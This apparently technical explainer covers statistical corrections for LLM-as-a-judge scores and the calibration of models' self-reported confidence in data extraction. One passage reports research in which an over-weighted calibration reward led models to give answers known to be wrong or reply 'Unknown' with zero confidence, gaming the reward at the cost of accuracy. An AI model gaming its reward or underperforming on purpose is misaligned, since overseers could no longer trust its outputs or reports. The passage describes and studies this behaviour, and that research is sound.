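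Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and add a confidence interval. They simulated a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true share of right answers, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled. The interval for the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

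### A small denominator

The corrected score is uncertain because all three rates in the formula are estimates. With n judged values, m₀ labelled wrong values and m₁ labelled right values, its approximate variance is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − f)²

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. Because of the squared denominator, the margin grows quickly as the judge becomes worse at telling right values from wrong ones. In the table below, the true share is always 82.8%, the judge always accepts 98% of right values, and there are 10,000 judged values and 100 labels of each kind:

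| Wrong values accepted | Denominator | Observed pass rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 82.8% | 82.8% ± 2.9 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 88.0% | 82.8% ± 5.0 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 93.2% | 82.8% ± 10.0 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 96.6% | 82.8% ± 31.4 |

If a judge accepts right and wrong values equally often, the correction's denominator is zero and its scores can't be corrected. Judging more values hardly reduces the variance. In the second row, the 10,000 judged values account for only 5% of it, and the 200 labels account for the rest.

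Lee and colleagues also ask whether the judge is worth using, since the same people could label a random sample and report the share that is right. On votes between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested would have given a narrower interval than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini would have given a narrower interval than human labels alone.

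### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of a random sample. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled values and subtracts that error from the judge's score on all the values.

Suppose people label a random 200 of 10,000 extracted values and find 166 right and 34 wrong. The judge accepts 14 of the wrong values and rejects 3 of the right ones, so it accepts a net 11 too many, or 5.5% of the sample. It accepts 88% of all 10,000 values, so the PPI estimate of accuracy is 88 − 5.5 = 82.5%.

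A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

estimate = share right in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all values − its pass rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ that minimizes the estimate's variance is about 0.77 here. The judge passed 177 of the 200 labelled values, or 88.5%, so the estimate is 83.0 + 0.77 × (88.0 − 88.5) = 82.6%. If the judge's verdicts don't help predict the human labels, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

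| Method, with the same 200 labels | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 88.0% | ± 0.6 |
| Human labels alone | 83.0% | ± 5.2 |
| Correction by error rates | 82.1% | ± 6.1 |
| PPI | 82.5% | ± 4.0 |
| PPI++ | 82.6% | ± 3.9 |

The raw score has the smallest margin and is the only estimate that is clearly wrong. The error-rate correction does worse than the human labels alone because a random sample contains only 34 wrong values. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples, if the labelled values are drawn at random from the same data.

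The benefit depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and calls a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.45, which makes the 200 labels worth about 360. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

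PPI fails when the labelled values no longer resemble the ones being judged. Suppose only 60% of the values in a new batch of poor scans are right. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will pass 74.8% of them. Subtracting the old 5.5 points gives 69.3%, which is far too high, while correcting by error rates gives 59%. Lee and colleagues prefer the second correction for this reason. But it assumes the judge's error rates stay the same, and poor scans may well change them, so it is safest to label some of the new batch.

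Using earlier results to choose which values to label next also breaks the usual assumptions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan, though newer versions allow adaptive labelling.

### Comparing two extractors

A judge's error rates can differ between extractors, so using one extractor's rates to correct both scores can distort a comparison. Suppose two extractors are both right on 80% of values, but the second makes more plausible mistakes. The judge accepts 98% of right values from either, 40% of the first extractor's wrong values and 60% of the second's. It therefore accepts 86.4% of the first extractor's values and 90.4% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first extractor's rates gives 80% and 86.9%. The correction increases a false gap of 4 points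 to 6.9, because it divides the gap by 0.58 (0.98 − 0.40).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real data. Mistral Large judged answers to exam questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Maths (true lead +0.3) |
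|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Error rates from one model, used for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sharing error rates between the two models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

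Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval far from zero rules out using shared error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't make them safe. In maths the interval included zero, and the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Fiedler also recommends stating which correction a report uses, how many labels it rests on and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. When the judge is poor, the right response is to make a weaker claim rather than switch to whichever method gives the most pleasing number.

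In simulations by Arawjo, significance tests on raw judge scores produced false positives even when the judge agreed closely with people. For many measures of agreement, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a small consistent bias stands out more when a judge's scores contain little random noise.

### Reliability coefficients

Because labels are expensive, some evaluators use statistics that don't require them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested one of the oldest, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient. It measures how consistently the items in a test rank the people who take it, and higher values mean more consistency.

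Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Every answer contained a random selection of the elements on its checklist, so the correct verdicts were known. Zhu replaced many of the absent elements with a sentence on the same subject that said something different. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each element was present and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

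The coefficient was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones, so it can't be read as a measure of the judge's reliability. It mostly reflected how much the answers differed in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only the spread in answer quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A batch of contracts that mixes clean files with very poor scans would likewise make almost any judge look reliable.

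Claude marked 10.4% of absent elements as present but only 0.1% of present elements as absent, so nearly all its errors were lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team can see which lines to rewrite. The real task would probably be harder, because the present elements in this test appeared in the answers word for word. Thirty answers had no usable verdicts, and counting every verdict on them as an error would raise the overall error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%.

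Choi and colleagues applied a reliability threshold of 0.7 to judges. Zhu makes the same objection to this threshold, because the reliability measure also depends on how much the texts vary.

### Kappa when nearly everything is right

Kappa uses labels, but it can be misleadingly low when nearly all of them are the same, as it was for the Spanish journalists, and a few ratings can then change it a lot. In the tax-court study, two experts rated the form of the model's summaries from 1 to 5 for 28 issues. They gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11, which means less agreement than expected by chance.

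The published averages show that one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two summaries a 4, and all the other ratings were 5. The experts never gave a 4 to the same summary, so they disagreed on six. Chance agreement was (24/28 × 26/28) + (4/28 × 2/28), or 80.6%, slightly above the observed 78.6%. If each expert had given the same number of 4s but they had both given a 4 to one of the same summaries, kappa would have been 0.26. With two such summaries, it would have been 0.63.

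Piccioli and colleagues therefore rely on Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays stable when ratings are lopsided. It was 0.98 for these ratings, which better reflects how often the experts agreed, but no coefficient can make up for a lack of bad summaries in the sample. Testing a judge on 100 contract values with two errors has the same problem, and only adding more wrong values to the test set can solve it.

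### Errors in the reference

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*. They used a small Llama model to extract 61 items from German radiotherapy notes on prostate cancer patients and compared the results with a research database that nurses and physicians had filled in during routine work. When a medical physicist reviewed the database entries for the ten test patients, about 7.5% needed correcting.

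Some values that the model seemed to have invented were in the notes but missing from the database. In 24 cases, the database had no date for a patient's first ECOG score, which rates how well someone copes with daily life, but the model returned one. Reviewers found a date in the notes in 23 of those cases, but only 14 of the model's 24 dates matched theirs.

Even a small share of reference errors can substantially distort a judge's measured error rates. Suppose the reference is wrong for 7.5% of the 828 correct values in the earlier example, so that about 62 correct values count as wrong. A judge working from the contract would rightly accept nearly all of them, which would raise its measured false-accept rate from 40% to about 55%. The corrected pass rate would fall from 82.8% to about 77%, which is only the share of values that match the faulty reference.

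Reviewing the cases where the judge and the reference disagree is an efficient way to find such errors. But correcting only those cases makes the judge look better than it is, because errors that the judge and the reference share remain uncorrected. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

Published benchmarks have similar problems. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) audited public answer keys, including ones for financial news, lease contracts and personal data. They found wrong labels and inconsistencies, where the key included an item in one text but left out an equivalent item in another. They give examples but no error rates. They work at Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such errors.

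They fixed the financial data partly by changing the schema, dropping five ambiguous fields, such as "Action" and "Sector", and merging two overlapping fields for places. Relabelling alone wouldn't have helped, because even careful people can't agree on a poorly defined field. Their new benchmarks may have the same problem. On insurance claims, all five models they tested, from the cheapest to the most expensive, got between 75.0 and 77.5% of fields right. The narrow range may mean that many of the remaining mismatches come from the answer key or the field definitions.

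### New versions of the judge

Even good error rates apply only to the version of the judge they were measured on. In the essay study, Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in every pair. The largest shift, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, was 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, and the smallest was 19. A school that switched between those two Sonnet versions from one year to the next could have mistaken the 133-point shift for a sharp decline in its students' writing. Keeping an old version isn't always possible, since another judge became unavailable partway through the study.

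Sunkavalli recommends using the same model version throughout, where the provider allows it, and regularly rescoring the same set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

Pass/fail verdicts contain less information than scores out of 1,000, so checking a judge of extraction requires a larger labelled set. If a new version of the judge accepts 60% of wrong values instead of 40%, only about four verdicts will change in a set of 20 wrong values. If four verdicts changed at random, they would all change in the same direction one time in eight. In a set of 100 wrong values, about 20 verdicts would change, which is easy to detect. The human labels remain valid for the new judge, so the check requires only new judge calls.

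## Asking a model for its confidence and testing the answer

A judge requires at least one more model call, plus a labelled sample to measure how often it errs. The extractor can report its own confidence in the same call that produces the record. The contract example used made-up confidences from 60 to 95%. Real ones usually vary much less and depend on how the prompt asks for them.

### Six ways to get a score

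| Method | Extra cost | What the score can reflect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number beside each field | A few tokens per field | The document, the field's description and the value | Often nearly the same for every field |
| One number for the record | Almost none | General problems, such as a poor scan | Doesn't show which field is wrong |
| A verbal band, such as "likely" | A few tokens per field | The same as a number | Someone has to convert the words to percentages |
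| A later question about a fixed value | One more call, including the contract | The finished value | The score changes with the wording of the question |
| Token probabilities | No extra call, if the provider supplies them | How many other continuations were plausible | Fluent errors score high |
| Agreement over repeated runs | One full extraction per run | Values that change between runs | Errors that every run repeats score high |

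A single confidence score for a whole record is ambiguous. It could mean the chance that an average field is right or the much lower chance that every field is right, so the prompt has to specify which.

Token probabilities measure how well each piece of text follows from the text before it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word fits but the statement is false. Similarly, a model that has begun to copy the wrong amount, EUR 84,000, from an older agreement will give the remaining digits a high probability. A correct value can also get a low probability if the model divides the probability between two forms of the same name, such as "Acme Corp." and "Acme Corporation".

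Agreement is the share of extra runs that return the same value as the first. With three extra runs, the only possible scores are 0, 33, 67 and 100%. The runs need some randomness, or they would all return nearly the same record. A program also needs a rule or a judge to recognise when two differently worded values mean the same thing.

Empty fields need a confidence score too. If the notice period field is empty, the prompt can ask how likely it is that the contract doesn't give one.

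### Calibration and ranking power

Suppose an extractor fills 100 fields and reports only two levels of confidence:

| Reported confidence | Fields | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 20 points |
| 85% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 25 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the values into bins by reported confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the values:

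ECE = Σ (values in bin / all values) × |share right − average confidence|

Here that gives 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.21.

AUROC compares each of the 72 right fields with each of the 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs. The right field has the higher confidence in 60 × 8 = 480 pairs. The two are tied in 60 × 20 + 12 × 8 = 1,296 pairs, which count as half:

AUROC = (480 + 648) / 2,016 = 0.56

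Lowering every report by 20 points, to 75% and 65%, removes the first gap and shrinks the second to 5 points. ECE falls to 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the reports are now almost perfectly calibrated. AUROC stays at 0.56 because the order of the fields hasn't changed, so the reports are no better for picking out the 28 wrong fields.

Confidence scores can also separate right fields from wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If the extractor reported 99% for every right field and 98% for every wrong one, AUROC would be 1, but ECE would be 0.27.

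The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Lowering every reported confidence by 20 points improves the score from 0.243 to 0.199. But reporting the overall accuracy, 72%, for every field would score 0.202, so the two confidence levels predict whether a value is right barely better than the overall accuracy does.

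Calibration is the easier of the two to repair, because anyone with a labelled sample can measure the gaps between reported confidence and actual accuracy and adjust the scores. But no adjustment can separate the 20 wrong fields reported at 95% from the 60 right ones, because they all have the same score.

### Older models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters whether a proposed answer was true or false. The confidence score, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "True". With no examples in the prompt, most scores were near 50% and calibration was poor. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration. On short-answer tasks, first showing the model several of its own answers to the same question also helped.

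In multiple-choice tests, the largest model seemed biased against "none of the above", and including that option worsened accuracy and calibration. An extractor makes a similar choice when it returns null, so its confidence in empty fields is worth checking separately.

Most of these models had only been trained to predict text. Chat models are usually also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies people prefer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models and found that the percentage a model reported was usually better calibrated than the agreement among its answers over ten runs. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for reported confidence and 0.078 for agreement.

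Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, also improved calibration. On science questions, ECE for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. But a measure based on the order of the scores rose only from 0.744 to 0.763, much as in the 100-field example.

Tian and colleagues also converted phrases such as "likely" to percentages in two ways. One used a survey of 123 people, and the other used the share of answers that were right for each phrase on a set of labelled questions. For GPT-4 on science questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.148 with the survey and 0.028 with the labelled questions. Verbal bands are therefore usable, but their percentages need to come from labelled questions rather than from what people usually mean by the phrases.

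Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results. The models they tested mostly reported confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were right much less often than that. Better prompts could reduce ECE substantially but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement separated them better.

The next generation of models still had trouble ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 medical exam questions, two thirds of them rephrased versions of the others. GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps between its average confidence in right answers (64.4%) and in wrong ones (59.0%). GPT-3.5 was right only 49% of the time but reported an average confidence of about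 82%.

GPT-4o's average confidence of 63% was below its accuracy of 74%, perhaps because the prompt made models divide 100% among four options. So its problem in this test was that it reported similar confidence for right and wrong answers, not that it was overconfident.

### Results from 2026

Reported confidence did much better in September 2026, in Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 100 questions from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions, and 99 remained after the researchers dropped a disputed one:

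| Score | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence reported with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Confidence from a later question | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three extra runs | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

Agreement did worst because the runs often repeated the same mistake. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, all three extra runs gave the same wrong answer. An error with full agreement can at best tie with a right answer, so these four limit AUROC to (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.78, close to the actual 0.765. For Sonnet, two of eight errors had full agreement, which limits AUROC to 0.875. Its actual AUROC was lower, so some right answers must also have had low agreement, possibly because the matching program didn't recognise different wordings of the same answer.

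These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors. Moving one of DeepSeek's nine errors from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.11. The researchers found that the answer key had wrongly rejected four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's. They checked only answers marked wrong, so any answers the key wrongly accepted are still marked correct.

The wording of the later question also affected the confidence scores. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in two other ways, including by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong. Scores changed by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, and the scores for 4 to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A team that changes its confidence prompt should therefore measure calibration again.

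Small models did far worse on the same kind of question. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 TriviaQA questions to seven open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On average, 91.7% of their confidence reports were 95% or higher, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli removed randomness from the output and used a single short prompt, so a fuller prompt might do better.

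Verbal bands didn't solve the problem in that study, but the test was poor. The prompt told models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without asking them to answer the question. Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of questions right.

Larger models also report only a few confidence values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, March 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78 to 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 reported exactly 95% confidence on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

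Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini. The Gemini figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Gemini's answers were right 78% of the time overall, so those it gave with 100% confidence were hardly more accurate than the others. If all the questions were pooled, these figures would limit the AUROC to about 0.6. The published AUROCs are averages over three sets of questions, which may explain some of the difference.

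Bunching also makes ECE unstable, because most bins are empty and a small change in bin boundaries can move a large share of the answers into a different bin. Dai and Wang recommend looking at the distribution of reports before interpreting any calibration figure. They also found that confidence reported on a scale of 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than on a scale of 0 to 100 for all seven models compared. The gain was small for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that confidence reflects all the available information.

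### A model's own answer and someone else's

A June 2026 study found that models report higher confidence in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in. In one version the answer appeared as the model's earlier reply, and in the other it was part of the user's message. The table shows how much higher average confidence was in the first version:

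| Form of confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points |
| Percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Verbal band | 27 points | 22 points |

The models rated all four options for each question. Since only one option can be right, the four scores should add up to 100%. For the open-weight models, the totals averaged 198 to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135 to 243% when they came from the user.

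The researchers recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This improved calibration, but three quarters of the options were wrong, so any change that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved it too. They didn't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the method helps to find errors or just lowers every score, like subtracting 20 points in the 100-field example. The wording of the question also changed, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the effect.

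For extraction, the equivalent is to give the model "annual fee: EUR 84,000" as an entry to check in a new call, without the earlier conversation. A team can compare AUROC for both versions on its own labelled fields before paying for the extra call.

### Why reports bunch near the top

Some bunching of confidence scores is appropriate. If an extractor gets 95% of its fields right, most of the scores it reports should be close to 95%. But easy questions can't fully explain Dai and Wang's results, because the models' accuracy was much lower than the confidence they reported most often.

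Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people talk about confidence, since both tend to use multiples of five. They offer no other evidence for this idea and didn't test it.

A preference for round numbers has better support. On the usual scale, 94% of GPT-5.2's reports were multiples of five. On a scale of 0 to 73, where multiples of five make up a fifth of the numbers, the share was still 77%. This preference explains why models use so few values, but not why the values are so high, since 50 is also a round number.

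Training after the text-prediction stage is a likely cause of the high values. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this later training, using token probabilities as the measure of confidence. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised ECE by 13 points, and the chat format added almost 3 more. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. One candidate is the reward model, which scores replies during RLHF. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct.

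Training that rewards only correct answers may also contribute to overconfidence, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models trained this way were the most overconfident of those they tested. They point out that the reward doesn't depend on reported confidence, so in theory it favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. It therefore seems to leave existing overconfidence uncorrected.

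A model may also have useful information about its accuracy that its reported confidence leaves out. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and other models to trace where their confidence comes from. It found that the models form a confidence signal while answering, store it just after the answer and retrieve it when asked for their confidence. The signal contains information that the token probabilities don't.

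*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a second study of small models, suggests how much of that information might be lost. A simple classifier using Gemma 3 4B's internal activity predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's reported confidence. Unlike the model, the classifier had learned from labelled answers, so the comparison probably overstates the loss.

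### Training models to report calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the reported confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and that maximum is p². For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the reported confidence is 60%, but only 0.24 if it is 95%. Since p² rises with p, the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

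They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were uncertain. The table also shows averages for six other question sets:

| Training and source of the score | AUROC, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
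| Correctness only, reported confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| With the Brier term, reported confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the Brier term, the model's confidence reports went from having no ranking power to being moderately useful for ranking answers, and accuracy on the trained task was almost the same (62.1%, against 63.0% without it). Token probabilities ranked the answers slightly better on that task but were poorly calibrated. The new training's advantage is clearest on the other tasks, where the alternatives did worse at ranking. Its ECE of 0.21 on those tasks is still as bad as in the 100-field example before the adjustment.

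If the Brier term is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more by giving an answer it knows to be wrong. With double the weight, the expected reward for an honest report is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0% earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On hard questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy was 21% when the reward was for correctness alone, 20% with the normal Brier term and 10% with the doubled one. On one set of maths problems, the doubled term reduced accuracy to almost zero. Some of the replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

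An extractor trained with a reward for calibration could learn to leave difficult fields empty. Its reported confidence would look well calibrated while its coverage fell, so anyone who trains for calibration should also measure coverage.

The training data also need examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to report the share of right answers as its confidence. The first version used only questions where the most common answer was right, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. After this planned version failed, Cacioli tried including the other questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774.

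The improved model nearly always reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it reported 5% and 77% of the time when it reported 95%, so both values were too extreme. Accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over the ten runs. But this score is the number of runs that gave the right answer, so calculating it requires the answer key. Ordinary agreement between runs is measured without a key, and a mistake repeated ten times would get the maximum score. The 0.999 therefore doesn't show that comparing repeated runs can find nearly all errors.

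More recent work has tried other training signals. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that reported confidence varied even between runs that gave the same answer. Its training method rewards agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones, and ignores the reported number. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) trains on both the reported number and the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

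## Whether reported confidence predicts extraction quality

In 2026, two models' reported confidence separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of about 0.95. Two studies from the same year found AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.77 for fields extracted from documents. Some of the gap comes from differences between the models, but extraction errors also have causes that trivia errors don't, such as a blurred scan or a figure taken from the wrong part of a contract.

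### Invoices

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) compared three common confidence signals on invoices and built a classifier, ExtractConf, to improve on them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, extracted fields such as tax numbers, addresses and dates. Kumar trained ExtractConf on 1,072 labelled fields and kept another 267 for testing. GPT-4o had extracted 73.4% of the test fields correctly.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
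|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier trained on text-recognition signals | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Full ExtractConf classifier, 40 signals | 0.928 | 0.199 |

Vague instructions are an unlikely cause of the low AUROC for reported confidence, since the prompt explained what each band of scores meant.

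The test set is too small to show which of the three untrained signals is best. It has 196 right fields and 71 wrong ones, which gives each of these AUROCs a margin of error of roughly ±0.07, or more if errors cluster by invoice. The full classifier's lead is too large to be chance, but the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled fields and knowing each field's type. Training on token probabilities and field types raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880, most of the way to the full classifier's 0.928. Kumar didn't train a classifier on reported confidence, so training might have improved that signal a lot too.

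ExtractConf has GPT-4o read each invoice in two ways. One prompt names the fields and requests a value for each, which tends to produce invented values because the model is expected to fill in every field. The other tells the model to scan the whole page and list the values it finds, which tends to miss inconspicuous ones. On the contract, the field-by-field prompt might return "automatic, 12 months" for the renewal while the page scan returns nothing, and the mismatch would lower that field's score. Repeating the field-by-field prompt five times might just produce the same invented clause each time. The classifier also measures the distance on the page between the places where the two readings found the value. Adding the page scan raised AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928, but that gain is within the margin of error.

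Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts an image of a page into text and gives a confidence score for each word. Signals based on OCR predicted errors slightly better than the model's token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.880. Kumar attributes this to most errors beginning in the document. If a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8, the model gives the 8 a high probability because the resulting number doesn't look odd. But the OCR score drops because it depends on how legible the word is.

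The results support this explanation less than they seem to. A difference of 0.016 means little with 267 fields, and the two most important signals in the full classifier don't measure legibility. Kumar calls them OCR confidence in the discussion, but defines them in the list of signals as the share of nearby OCR text that closely matches the extracted value. They therefore compare GPT-4o's reading with that of a separate OCR program. This can catch a misread digit, but not an annual fee of EUR 84,000 taken from an older agreement that the contract mentions, because that figure is on the page.

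One of the paper's main results can't be right as stated. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy when ExtractConf accepts the 80% of test fields with the highest scores. That would be 214 of the 267 fields, but only 196 fields in the whole test set were extracted correctly, so accuracy couldn't exceed 92%. The 99.1% probably applies to a smaller share of the fields.

### Other ways to score a field

Trained classifiers can lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar documents. ExtractConf's AUROC fell to 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop with a newer extractor, Gemini 3 Flash. They gave its output to a small open-weight model that locates each value on the page, and trained a classifier on that model's internal activity. The classifier's AUROC was 0.914 on documents like those in the training set, compared with 0.730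 for a classifier trained on the small model's token probabilities, but it fell to 0.543 and 0.795 on two unfamiliar kinds of form. They didn't test reported confidence, which needs no training data.

A language model can judge extractions without training data. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) tests judge scores on output from five extractors, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its method, CONSTRUCT, combines five differently worded calls to GPT-4.1 mini. On all four datasets, CONSTRUCT's scores separated right fields from wrong ones better than simpler judges' scores did. Among the simpler judges, asking about each field in a separate call worked better than asking about all of them at once. The paper gives AUROCs only in charts, and Goh and Mueller's company, Cleanlab, developed CONSTRUCT. The paper also doesn't test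 the confidence that an extractor reports with its own output, so it doesn't show whether a judge is worth the extra calls.

### Research papers and newer extractors

Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026), in *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, did test reported confidence on newer models. Five models extracted 18 fields, such as the sample size and the software used, from 43 psychology papers. They returned a confidence from 0 to 1 with each value, and could answer "check" instead of guessing. People graded the answers against an existing human-coded dataset. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, where lower is better, that each model would have got by reporting its overall accuracy for every field:

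| Extractor | Average confidence | Share right | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, same confidence for every field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 0.767 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 0.673 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 91.0% | 0.630 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
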